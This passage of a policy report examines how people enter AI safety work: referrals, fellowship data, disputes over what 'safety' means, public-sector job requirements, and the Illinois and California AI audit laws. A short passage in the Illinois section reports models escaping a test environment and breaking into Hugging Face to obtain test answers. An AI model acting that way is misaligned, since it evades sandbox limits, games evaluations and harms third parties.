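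Some very experienced people have little public work to show. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research before the company released it, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Academics have more freedom to publish but often lack access to the newest models. AI now writes so much code that a tidy repository is weaker evidence of its owner's skill than it was a few years ago.

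### Referrals and work trials

Many employers give more weight to a recommendation from someone they trust than to credentials, interviews or publications. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. He reports in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* that they relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation.

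The employers' reason was a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can look after only a few juniors, so a bad hire takes up time that a better one could have used. References from outside the field were not much help because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A referee who has supervised many AI safety researchers can compare the candidate with the others, and the employer may remember how the referee's last recommendation turned out. MATS has an interest in this finding, since its mentors write such references, but the reasoning is plausible.

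The programme's admissions data show a smaller effect than the interviews suggest. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who did not. Part of this gap arises because people who dropped out early often never submitted references. Among experimental-track applicants who reached the mentors, having such a referee predicted shortlisting only slightly better than chance.

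Referrals leave out people who have never worked with anyone in the field, no matter how good those people are. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a random person from the internet.

One way around the problem is a paid work trial, in which the employer hires a candidate for a short period, gives her real tasks and then decides whether to keep her on. Research on other occupations broadly supports testing candidates on the work itself. Some employers told Teichman they would like four-week trials, which would let them look at four or five times as many people as the present fellowships do. Others wanted longer than three months, because a shorter period did not show who could work without close supervision.

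Work trials are hard on people who already have a job, since few can take a month's leave to compete for another one. A visa or an employment contract may also forbid a trial. If whoever chooses the candidates for trials relies on recommendations, people without connections are no better off.

### Whether a field without entry rules is open

People without connections in AI safety can still enter the field. Of the 189 applicants on MATS shortlists, 140 had no referee at an AI safety organisation. MATS also found that applicants' chances hardly depended on how many kinds of earlier AI safety involvement they listed, such as courses and research programmes.

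Defenders of informal routes also argue that these routes admit people without degrees and judge their work directly. Yudkowsky, who taught himself, is the obvious example. But the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a survey of early MATS fellows, reports that 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. The programme does not insist on a doctorate, which some public employers prefer or require, but these figures leave few or no respondents without a degree.

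Even programmes with open applications can have few places. When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Ryan Kidd, who helps to run it, wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who could not find anything better. The acceptance rate for summer 2026 was little more than a third of that. Unless applicants have become much weaker, MATS is now turning away many people who could do the work.

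This is occupational closure in effect, though the cause seems to be a lack of mentors more than any wish to protect salaries. An AI safety applicant who was rejected because nobody on the panel knew her referee may never learn why, whereas someone who fails a licensing examination knows what the requirement was and can study, sit it again or campaign to change it. A fair public examination could be an easier way in for the AI safety applicant.

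### The charge of insularity

Critics of the informal system worry about research quality as well as fairness to applicants. Transformer argues that a handful of ideas can dominate when funders, company staff and non-profit researchers live and socialise in the same few places, mainly the San Francisco Bay Area and London. One example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that examines a network part by part. Researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of computer science, complained that newcomers to the subject ignored mainstream conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods.

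People in the field defend the arrangement mostly by arguing that it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed. In the comments on the Transformer article, one reader called the criticism a few years out of date and noted that BlueDot Impact now advertises its courses on LinkedIn. Another pointed to a £15 million grant scheme through which Britain's AI Security Institute had tried to bring in traditional academics.

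These replies address recruitment better than scrutiny. Advertising brings in new applicants, but if the same mentors select them and the same forum readers judge their work, the field may grow without gaining critics. One reader did address scrutiny, saying that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference. But in the alumni survey, only about a third of the 106 people analyzed reported a paper at a top-tier conference, although the newest fellows had had little time to write one.

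Evidence from published papers suggests that AI ethics researchers are insular too. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that ethics researchers kept to their own side nearly as much as safety researchers did. A few people connected the two camps, with 5% of papers accounting for more than 85% of the links between them.

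The division may be less sharp than this suggests. By the same study's keyword count, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both camps. But the study leaves out preprints and forum posts, as does *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature. The conference data therefore largely omit the researchers whom Transformer criticises for avoiding conferences, and including them might widen the gap.

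### The dispute over what "safety" means

Safety and ethics researchers also disagree about whose work counts as AI safety. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an insider's account, says that people in the field came to use "AI safety" as shorthand for preventing an existential catastrophe, though the term also covers other problems. Ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased hiring software or loss of privacy, and many of them consider this safety work too.

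"Safety" can mean different things in law and policy. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill mainly about mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. At the British AI summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes.

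Ethics researchers and safety researchers each have a serious complaint about the other. Roytburg and Miller describe the ethics researchers' complaint as a "distraction argument", which holds that worrying about unlikely future disasters draws money and attention away from people AI is harming now. Safety researchers, or engineers generally, may answer that demands for justice and inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. The first complaint is weaker if catastrophe is fairly likely. The second does not apply to every ethics project, since an auditor can measure whether a hiring tool rejects one group more often than another.

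The catastrophic-risk side has been gaining ground, at least in published papers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conference series and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. They also report that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Much of this gap follows from their definitions. The models had to put each paper in a single category, and their instructions placed catastrophic risk under safety, and harm to people and groups under ethics. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore usually count as ethics, even if its authors called it safety research.

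Silva and Oduro's firmer evidence comes from the policies AI companies publish. Most of these policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, but have no equivalent for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

In Abbott's terms this is a contest over jurisdiction, and a credential would make the outcome matter more. An examination for AI safety auditors based on the catastrophic meaning of safety would test candidates on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Under the broader meaning, it would also ask them how to find out whether a benefits system treats disabled claimants fairly. Whichever group wrote the syllabus would have an advantage, because its members would already know most of the material. Ahmed studies this contest and also has a position in it. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said policymakers should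 turn to experts on the social aspects of AI as much as to technical experts, "if not first".

Defining the field by its purpose could end the quarrel. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the view that any research project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition would include bias and privacy researchers, and it would match what most people would take "AI safety" to mean. But employers would still need to know which kind of safety work a person could do, since a specialist in biased lending may have no idea how to test whether a model can help people misuse pathogens. Abbott's divided jurisdiction, in which each group handles its own kind of harm, seems more likely than a single profession.

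A broader definition would not remove the informal barriers either, because AI ethics has its own. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) draws on interviews with 75 technologists, including developers, artists and activists. Among them, ethics work that used numbers, automated tools or academic authority had gained some legitimacy, but work based on people's own experience of harm had not. A woman who knows from experience how a system fails people like her might need a dataset before people in either field took her seriously.

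## Entry requirements in government institutes and universities

A small AI safety charity can hire someone largely on a trusted colleague's recommendation, but government institutes and universities usually have to publish a job's requirements and reject anyone who doesn't meet them. Their job notices therefore show which formal requirements newcomers already face in a field with no established credential of its own.

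### Seven job notices

Two of the job notices compared here come from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* is for a team that studies whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently under test, and *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* concerns AI systems that design proteins and other molecules. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advertised two similar jobs, one for an evaluator of biological models and one for an expert on how well models can hack.

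The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites interest in about 40 temporary posts enforcing the EU's AI Act, some of which may go to AI safety specialists. *Contract staff selection procedures always open for registration*, a page from the EU's personnel selection office (EPSO), gives the general rules for such staff. The university posts are the University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026) and UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026), which is at the centre Stuart Russell founded.

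All seven job notices are in English, date from 2026 and were publicly available online. They cover three governments and two universities, with two notices from each national institute because one employer may set different requirements for similar jobs. The sample can show that a requirement exists and that employers disagree about what similar work requires. Because it is small and was chosen for variety, it cannot show how common a requirement is, and the notices do not show who was hired.

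| Post | Degree | Experience | Nationality or clearance | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, model transparency | None specified | Research or engineering with language models; a record of good work | Any nationality considered; basic security check | Technical assessment, interviews |
| AI Security Institute, biological models | None specified | Hands-on work with biological AI models | Two levels of vetting, the higher usually needing about 10 years' UK residence | Take-home test, interviews |
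| CAISI, biological models | Does not count | One year of specialised work at a set grade level | Federal suitability check; CAISI required US citizenship for a related post | Check against minimum requirements, no ranking |
| CAISI, hacking | Bachelor's in computer science, or another bachelor's with enough mathematics and computing | One year of offensive security work at a set grade level | Current top-secret clearance | Check against minimum requirements, no ranking |
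| European Commission, technology specialist | Three years of university | Skills in at least one listed area, no minimum number of years | EU citizenship; two EU languages | Reasoning tests, interview |
| University of York, lecturer | PhD in AI or safety analysis, or equivalent experience | Knowledge of both subjects | None listed | Interview |
| UC Berkeley, research scientist | PhD in any field | Preferred, not required | None listed; limited visa sponsorship | Research statement, three referees |

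### What the requirements select for

Britain's AI Security Institute selects people who can show they have already done similar work. For its transparency team, it asks for a record of "technical publications, blog posts, or other publicly visible contributions", and it counts earlier training through MATS or a similar programme as a useful signal for research scientists. The AI safety community's informal credentials therefore count in a state agency too. A self-taught researcher with a good blog has a real chance of being hired, perhaps a better one than a company researcher who cannot publish.

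CAISI's two job notices have opposite rules on degrees. The notice for biological models states that "Education cannot be used to qualify" for the post. But its examples of suitable experience include "numerous relevant scientific publications" and, for the higher grade, a widely used benchmark or model. Few people publish that much biology without a doctorate, so the post is probably less open to people without one than the rule suggests.

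For the hacking post, CAISI requires a bachelor's degree, either in computer science or in another subject with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing. Half of those 30 hours must be in statistics and mathematics, including calculus. Someone who had spent ten years finding flaws in software but had left university without a degree could not qualify. The duties are mostly matching AI tests to real attackers' methods and briefing officials on the results, which do not seem to require calculus.

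Degree requirements for these jobs depend heavily on how the American government classifies them, even when the work overlaps. CAISI lists the biological evaluator as an IT specialist and the hacking expert as a computer scientist, and each occupation has its own federal qualification standard. Under the IT standard, even an evaluator of protein models must demonstrate "customer service". A third CAISI notice, for a biologist to lead chemical and biological security evaluations of language models, includes a degree in a field such as biology or agriculture among its basic requirements.

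The European Commission's AI Office asks legal officers for a master's degree in law and two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's and three years. For AI safety specialists, it accepts three years of university study in any subject and describes the skills it wants, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), interpretability and risk assessment. A recruiter can ask for a law degree because people broadly agree on what it covers. AI safety researchers have no comparable standard qualification, so in Larson's terms they have not "standardised the producer" as lawyers have.

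The Berkeley centre's only basic requirement is a doctorate or its international equivalent, so a researcher with a master's degree and a dozen papers on alignment would be ineligible. The doctorate can be in any subject, but a historian would be unlikely to get the job because the centre prefers a technical doctorate and expertise in areas such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A 2025 UC Berkeley notice for a post in AI safety and security also required a doctorate and listed experience of AI safety only as a preference.

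York accepts equivalent experience in place of a doctorate, but the lecturer must know safety analysis, the engineering discipline of working out how a system could fail and cause harm. The department's group has worked on it for nearly four decades and has links with Rolls-Royce and Jaguar Land Rover. Many alignment researchers would not meet this requirement, since even an expert on deceptive language models may never have studied safety analysis. The dispute over what "safety" means therefore affects who can get a job with "AI safety" in the title.

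### Requirements of the work and requirements of the institution

Other employers' requirements help show what the work needs. In its *Research Scientist* notice, FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies alignment and security, welcomes "unconventional backgrounds" and suggests a PhD or several years of research experience. It hires people in most countries. If FAR.AI can do good alignment research on those terms, the research itself does not require citizenship or a second European language, though a public official may still need them.

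Some requirements in the table relate directly to the work, such as experience with biological models for someone who will evaluate them, while others come from the institution. The AI Office requires its staff to have met any military service obligations in their own country, and York expects a teaching qualification or a willingness to earn one. A teaching qualification makes sense for a lecturer, but it doesn't affect her ability to find faults in an AI system.

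Some evaluators need security clearance because their work involves secret information. For example, comparing a model's hacking with the methods of foreign intelligence services requires reading secret reports on those methods. CAISI accepts only applicants who already hold clearance, because the job involves access to classified material from the start. This largely limits applicants to people from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and their contractors. The AI Security Institute sponsors successful candidates for its biological post through vetting after choosing them, which opens the job to people from universities and companies, though not to most recent arrivals in Britain.

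The languages needed also depend on the job. An AI Office official who questions companies and works with national regulators may well need two, while a colleague who writes evaluation software could probably manage in English.

A new AI safety credential could at most replace requirements about a person's ability to do the work. For instance, an employer might stop requiring a computer science degree if the credential tested the relevant skills better. It would not replace nationality rules, so an American who held it would still be ineligible for the AI Office.

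### Why public employers use formal criteria

Public employers owe applicants equal treatment because taxpayers fund the jobs and any eligible person may compete for them. In its 2025 notice *Research Scientist*, the AI Security Institute commits to recruiting "by merit on the basis of fair and open competition". When several officials read hundreds of applications, a written rule helps them treat similar people alike and prevents any one official from quietly waiving a degree requirement for a former colleague.

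Rejected applicants may also challenge the decision, and both CAISI notices direct them to a reconsideration process. An official can easily defend a rejection by pointing to a transcript that is nine semester hours short, but would have more trouble proving that an applicant lacked "good research taste", which the British institute requires of research scientists. Research taste may well matter more than the nine hours, but officials in formal systems tend to favour what they can document over what is most useful to know.

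Pay grades create further requirements. CAISI may fill each post at either of two grades. The lower requires a year of specialised experience equivalent to GS-12, a level on the federal pay scale, and the higher requires a year equivalent to GS-14. The experience has to justify the salary as well as prepare someone for the job. Britain's institute pays more than its own scale allows by adding a "technical allowance" to base salary. Under the transparency notice, a level 4 researcher earned £85,000 to £95,000, of which only £44,195 was base salary. Without the allowance, the institute would have had to pay much less or put the same person in a more senior grade.

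Formal entry requirements also help the Commission defend its decisions in court. AI Office staff can demand documents from companies and help impose fines, and a company that loses a case may challenge the competence or impartiality of the people who investigated it. The Commission can respond by citing their recognised qualifications and its conflict-of-interest rules. These do not prove that an investigator understood the model, but they are easier to present as evidence than an informal reputation earned on a web forum.

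### Why universities ask for doctorates

A doctorate trains students to do research. The student spends several years on an original problem, usually publishes some of the results, and defends the work before specialists. Finishing shows that the student can complete a project and answer expert criticism. The Berkeley researcher will write peer-reviewed articles, so practice at satisfying reviewers is relevant to the job, although a person can get that practice without a doctorate.

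Universities also need staff who can supervise doctoral students, and the Berkeley post includes mentoring them. A supervisor with a doctorate knows how large a thesis project should be and what examiners expect, and many universities restrict formal supervision to people with a doctorate or comparable research experience. The requirement is weaker for jobs that do not involve leading research. In 2025, UC Berkeley required only a bachelor's degree for an assistant specialist and preferred some familiarity with the alignment literature.

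Some posts exist only to bring people into academic careers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Postdoctoral Research Opportunity on AI Safety*, also from 2025, is part of a fellowship programme meant to encourage "outstanding PhD recipients" to become academics, so applicants without a doctorate are ineligible.

Universities benefit from this rule because it creates demand for a qualification that only they can award. Closure theorists would expect this, though the rule would also exist if universities cared only about research. A more practical worry is that AI changes a great deal during a doctorate. Someone who finishes a five-year doctorate in 2026 began it before ChatGPT came out, and the models she first studied are long obsolete. Her degree is better evidence that she can do research than that she knows current systems.

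### How organisations come to resemble one another

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained the spread of such rules by arguing that organisations in the same field grow alike, a process they called isomorphism. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts how Powell, then teaching at Yale, saw the same thing happen among students, who changed from bright clothes into white shirts and navy jackets before job interviews. He and DiMaggio identified three pressures that make organisations grow alike.

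Coercive pressure comes from organisations that control money or make the rules. Mimetic pressure arises when managers are unsure what to do and copy others who seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share a training and carry the same standards from one employer to the next. DiMaggio and Powell observed these pressures at WNET, a public television station in New York that was losing government funding. The station had to avoid offending its critics in Washington, and consultants advised it to replace its small, independent departments with a more top-down structure, like that of other broadcasters.

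Coercion is the easiest influence to see in the job notices. CAISI is part of a federal agency and follows the federal handbook on qualifications, while the AI Office follows the EU's staff rules, so each resembles its parent government more than it resembles foreign institutes that do the same work. Britain deliberately gave its institute more freedom, but only for some jobs. According to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* page, the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, but non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service rules.

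Normative pressure is also plausible, because people move between the institutes. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute for its safety unit, and at least two of its staff moved to the British institute in 2025. People who move bring ideas about what a good candidate looks like. Those who trained at MATS, for example, may start to mention it in job notices. Copying is harder to establish. The AI Office and the British institute both list red-teaming and interpretability, but this might be only because both need people with these skills.

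DiMaggio and Powell thought that organisations could grow alike without becoming any better at their work. If one institute began to require a future AI safety certificate and four others copied it within two years, outsiders might take the agreement of five governments as strong evidence that the certificate identifies good evaluators, even though four of them had only copied the first. The notices from 2026 show no such agreement yet. The British institute specifies no degree, CAISI has opposite rules for two similar jobs, and the AI Office accepts a degree in any subject.

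### Less favouritism, fewer candidates

Formal rules most help people without connections. A computer science graduate in Bucharest who speaks Romanian and English can work out whether she is eligible to work at the AI Office, and if not, why, without having met anyone in Berkeley or London.

A minimum requirement does little to prevent favouritism among the people who meet it. CAISI advertised its posts under a "direct-hire" power for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Under that power, every applicant who meets the minimum goes forward to the hiring official without being rated or ranked. The official can still choose an acquaintance who has the right degree and experience. The British institute has fewer formal barriers but sets candidates a technical exercise, which could limit favouritism more effectively, particularly if the markers did not know whose work they were reading.

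The case against formal rules is that they exclude people an employer badly needs. In September 2025, Transformer reported that the AI Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that the pool of AI experts with European nationality was "very small". Pressure to balance nationalities narrowed it further, and rigid pay scales made it hard to outbid companies. The office then had more than 125 staff, while the British institute, which started a year earlier, had about 250, including about 90 technical staff.

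This comparison is suggestive at best. Britain's institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget, and could pay technical staff above normal civil service rates. Either advantage might explain its faster growth, even under the same nationality rules. The AI Office also has a law to enforce, so it must recruit lawyers and other staff that a research institute may need fewer of.

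The two arguments conflict more over some requirements than others. A fair test of the work gives applicants without connections a chance and excludes few capable people. A citizenship rule also limits officials' discretion, but it excludes capable foreigners, so a government has to justify it on grounds of loyalty, security or law. A degree requirement falls between the two, depending on how well degrees predict performance.

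York's phrase "or equivalent experience" keeps the doctorate as the usual route while also letting in an outstanding researcher who never took one. But the panel must then decide whether four years at a non-profit, or a series of well-regarded forum posts, is equivalent. A panel member who knows the applicant, or the people who praised the posts, will more readily accept that it is.

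## Laws that decide who may audit AI developers

A statute can decide who may sell a service to every company in a state. Illinois and California both passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois requires the largest developers to have an annual audit but leaves the auditor's qualifications vague. California set up a register of auditors and a scheme for recognising expert ones, but it does not yet require any frontier developer to hire an auditor.

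### What the Illinois audit covers

American state laws define a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois audit rule applies only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From January 2028, each such developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the Illinois Act.

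To comply with the Act, a company mainly has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must set thresholds for catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. If the framework sets a limit of 15 out of 20 hacking tasks, as in the earlier example, the auditor must determine whether the company kept to it, but does not have to give an opinion on whether the limit was sensible. The auditor must also explain any material departure from the Act, assess the company's internal controls and recommend improvements.

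Such an audit might catch an incident like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew about this and a similar failure only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. That is a little too strong, since Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity. But an auditor who can read internal records would have a fair chance of finding an incident that a developer had kept quiet.

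It is less certain that she would call it a violation. Under the Illinois Act, the incidents a developer must report include loss of control over a model, if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model, if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody might fit neither description.

The auditor is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company published in redacted form. But the company may forbid her to copy material or take notes, and may require her to read it on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes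 in $500 million, so a critical public report may worry it more than the fine.

The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with frontier safety experts. Neither she nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay her, but no part of the payment may depend on her findings. No state body approves her beforehand. The developer decides whether she is competent, and the attorney general could presumably dispute the choice later.

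### An audit without a profession

In an opinion article reprinted in The Korea Times as *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?*, James and Chase Malackowski objected that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". They argued that accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written controls but would have to add knowledge of frontier models to their methods. Specialist evaluators have that knowledge, but they test models and do not certify that a company has obeyed a law, while standards bodies write methods and do not sign audits.

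Both men have a commercial interest in this argument. They founded AIQA Global, which sells AI governance and assurance and is well placed to supply a new assurance profession if developers and legislators come to believe AI needs one. Their description of the market is still plausible. Latham & Watkins also told its clients that the competence and independence rules would probably leave few qualified auditors at first. It suggested looking at firms that audit cybersecurity or algorithms and might gain the remaining expertise by 2028.

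The Act forbids evaluators from having a financial interest in the companies they examine. In their article, the Malackowskis overstate this obstacle by writing that the Act forbids the research relationships many evaluators have with those companies. An evaluator who wrote an unpaid joint paper with a developer's staff may well be eligible. Eligibility is less clear for evaluators who depend on the developer for free computing, which is common.

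They did not consider the gap a flaw in the law. They said that a technology arrives first, then someone finds a way to measure it, and then a profession forms around the measurement. They cited Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products; grain grading at the Chicago Board of Trade; and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which made independent auditors part of the regulation of public companies.

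These examples support different conclusions. American states had licensed public accountants for years before 1933, so Congress could rely on an existing profession, which Illinois could not do. Electrical testing and grain grading depended on a trusted institution with a good measure, and neither example shows that individual inspectors needed a licence. If these two are the better parallels, AI auditing first needs a reliable way to measure what a company's safeguards achieve, and a credential for auditors could come later or perhaps not at all.

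The market may also be too small for a conventional profession. Few companies train models on this scale and earn this much, so the Illinois rule may lead to only ten or twenty audits a year, which a handful of teams could do. It would be hard to run an examination board for so few people, and even harder to collect enough later results to tell whether the examination worked.

### California's register, clause by clause

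AB 1405, which California enacted two months after the Illinois Act, creates a public register, one of the institutions the Malackowskis found missing. The enacted text, on CalMatters' bill page, defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A team that tests a model for dangerous abilities only for the developer's own information, and not to assess legal compliance, is not conducting a covered audit and does not have to register.

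California's frontier AI law does not require audits, so for now a covered audit of a frontier developer under that law would be one the company chose to commission. The register would also cover audits under any other state law on AI.

From 1 January 2029, the central clause will bar anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered audit unless they are on the register, which the state's Government Operations Agency will run.

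To register, an auditor gives the agency a business name and contact details, a list of the California laws under which she conducts audits, and a description of her services of up to 500 words. She must list any relevant certifications or accreditations she holds, but the statute does not require her to have any, or to pass an exam or hold a degree. She also submits a standard operating procedure that names the auditing standards she applies and explains the basis for any claims she makes about the accuracy or reliability of her methods. She may black out trade secrets. The annual fee cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

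A registered auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This condition matters because the field has few such standards. An auditor of a bank's accounts has a manual to follow, but an auditor of a company's tests for deceptive behaviour may find that several research groups use different methods and that none is generally accepted.

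AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to the company to include six parts: the audit's scope and objectives; the results, with supporting documents; suggested remedies for deficiencies, where appropriate; a description of whether the company followed its internal safety rules; the audit's limitations; and a signed statement that the auditor has followed the statute. The part on limitations may be the most useful, because the auditor must disclose anything within the scope that she did not assess and any material gaps in her access. A developer that let her see only half the test logs could not present the audit as complete. Unlike the Illinois Act, AB 1405 does not require the company to publish the report.

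The statute also requires auditors to be independent. An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity, although reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count as one. She may not audit a system she helped design. Nobody on her team may seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, and she may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the matters under audit.

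The same list contains the only rule about competence, which requires the people on the audit to "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" that the work needs, including any specialised expertise. Because the rule applies to the team, a machine-learning researcher who has never run an audit and an auditor who cannot write code could satisfy it together. The auditor judges whether the team meets the rule, and the agency can investigate only after somebody has reported a violation.

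Anyone can make such a report through the agency's website, and an auditor may not punish an employee who does so. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from its register after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem, and it can refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must also keep their audit records for at least ten years, so an investigator could check the evidence long after the model was obsolete.

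### Separate terms for accountants

Licensed accountants must register like other AI auditors, but AB 1405 lets them meet several of its requirements by following their own profession's rules. Those rules are California's accountancy law and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct and attestation standards. The attestation standards govern how an accountant checks and reports on another party's claims.

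| Matter | Other registered auditors | Licensed accountants who follow their own standards |
|---|---|---|
| Registration from 2029 | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Audit report | Six parts set by the statute | A report on the same subject under accounting standards |
| Independence and competence | Seven standards set by the statute | Accountancy law and AICPA standards |
| Further professional standards from the agency | Binding | Apparently not binding |
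| Violations | The agency investigates and may remove the auditor | The agency notifies the Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back |

The competence rule is one of the standards that accountants satisfy in this way. An accounting firm does not have to show the state agency that its team understands AI, as long as it complies with a code that requires professional competence and due care. An accountant who took on an audit she did not understand would breach that code, but other accountants would decide whether she had understood it.

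The agency may also add standards on independence and competence to the same list, but on a plain reading, accountants who follow their own rules would satisfy these automatically. If the agency decided in 2031 that every audit team must include someone who had passed a practical test in evaluating language models, a small research group would have to comply, but a large accounting firm might not have to. The agency could try to use its general power to make regulations to require accountants to meet such standards too.

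In Abbott's terms, the statute is a settlement between occupations. It recognises accountants as AI auditors on the basis of their accounting licence and leaves them in control of their own standards and discipline. They don't have exclusive control of AI audits, because anyone may register. The state directly regulates technical evaluators, who have no licensing board or binding code.

An earlier version of the bill provided only for auditors to "enrol", from January 2027, and its official summary did not mention accountants. Legislators then postponed the scheme by two years, renamed it a registry and added the accountants' terms. In the same rewrite, they dropped a rule that barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and kept only the ban on job-seeking during the audit. The text does not show who asked for these changes, but the added terms benefited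 accountants, and dropping the rule benefited auditors who hope to work for a developer.

One good reason to treat accountants separately is that they already answer to a board that can take away their livelihood, whereas an AI evaluator who loses her registration can still test models outside the covered audits. Two sets of independence rules for one audit would also add cost and probably some confusion. Accountants also have decades of experience dealing with paying clients who dislike the result of an audit.

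But their record on that last point is mixed, as the Enron scandal showed, and accountants don't have to show that they can recognise a badly designed evaluation to get a licence. The Board of Accountancy will have to investigate complaints that depend on judging how well an evaluation was designed. If a firm approved a set of hacking tests in which the model had been told to give up after one attempt, the board's investigators would need outside experts to see that this was a fault. The statute is also unclear about whether the agency could itself remove an accountant from the AI register while the board was still investigating.

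### Closure or consumer information

The register is a low barrier to entry. An auditor needs no degree, sponsor or supervised training, and the cap on fees prevents the state from using high fees to limit the number of auditors. The paperwork will be a greater burden for a university group that wants to do one audit than for a firm that does fifty, but a competent auditor ought to be able to produce it.

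Registration also lets clients, and legislators who read a summary of an audit, look up which standards an auditor uses and what evidence she offers for her methods. Almost all of this information comes from the auditor herself. The agency must publish what she submitted, beside a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement. It must also keep misconduct reports for as long as she stays registered plus ten years, and share them with other state bodies when enforcement requires it. It is not required to publish these reports, so a client could read an auditor's 500-word description of herself without learning that three former employees had complained about her.

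In its present form, the law only weakly restricts who may audit and gives buyers only limited information about auditors. Two clauses could make it more restrictive without a new vote in the legislature. Under one, the agency could adopt competence standards that only some applicants can meet. Under the other, the entry for certifications could become important by custom. If most registered auditors list a private certificate, a cautious developer may stop considering those who leave the line blank, even though the state does not require a certificate and nobody has shown that certificate holders do better audits.

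### SB 813 and designated verifiers

California's other law, SB 813, is about expertise, and accounts of it differ because the bill changed so much. It began in February 2025 as a proposal on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text a month later. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025), describes a bill under which the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have civil immunity for harm the models caused. Legislators then reduced the immunity to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

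A later version of the bill dropped the certificates for models and proposed a state commission on AI standards. Auditors who met its criteria could become "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), able to judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called them "effectively super-auditors". The commission was also removed before the final vote. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) page records seven votes against the bill in the Senate in January 2026 and none in August.

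The remaining provisions in the enacted text, on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page, require the Government Operations Agency to write the application requirements for IVOs, the criteria for choosing them, and procedures for suspending or dropping them by January 2028. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the state must certify the organisations by that date, but the text requires the criteria by then and sets no deadline for designating any organisation.

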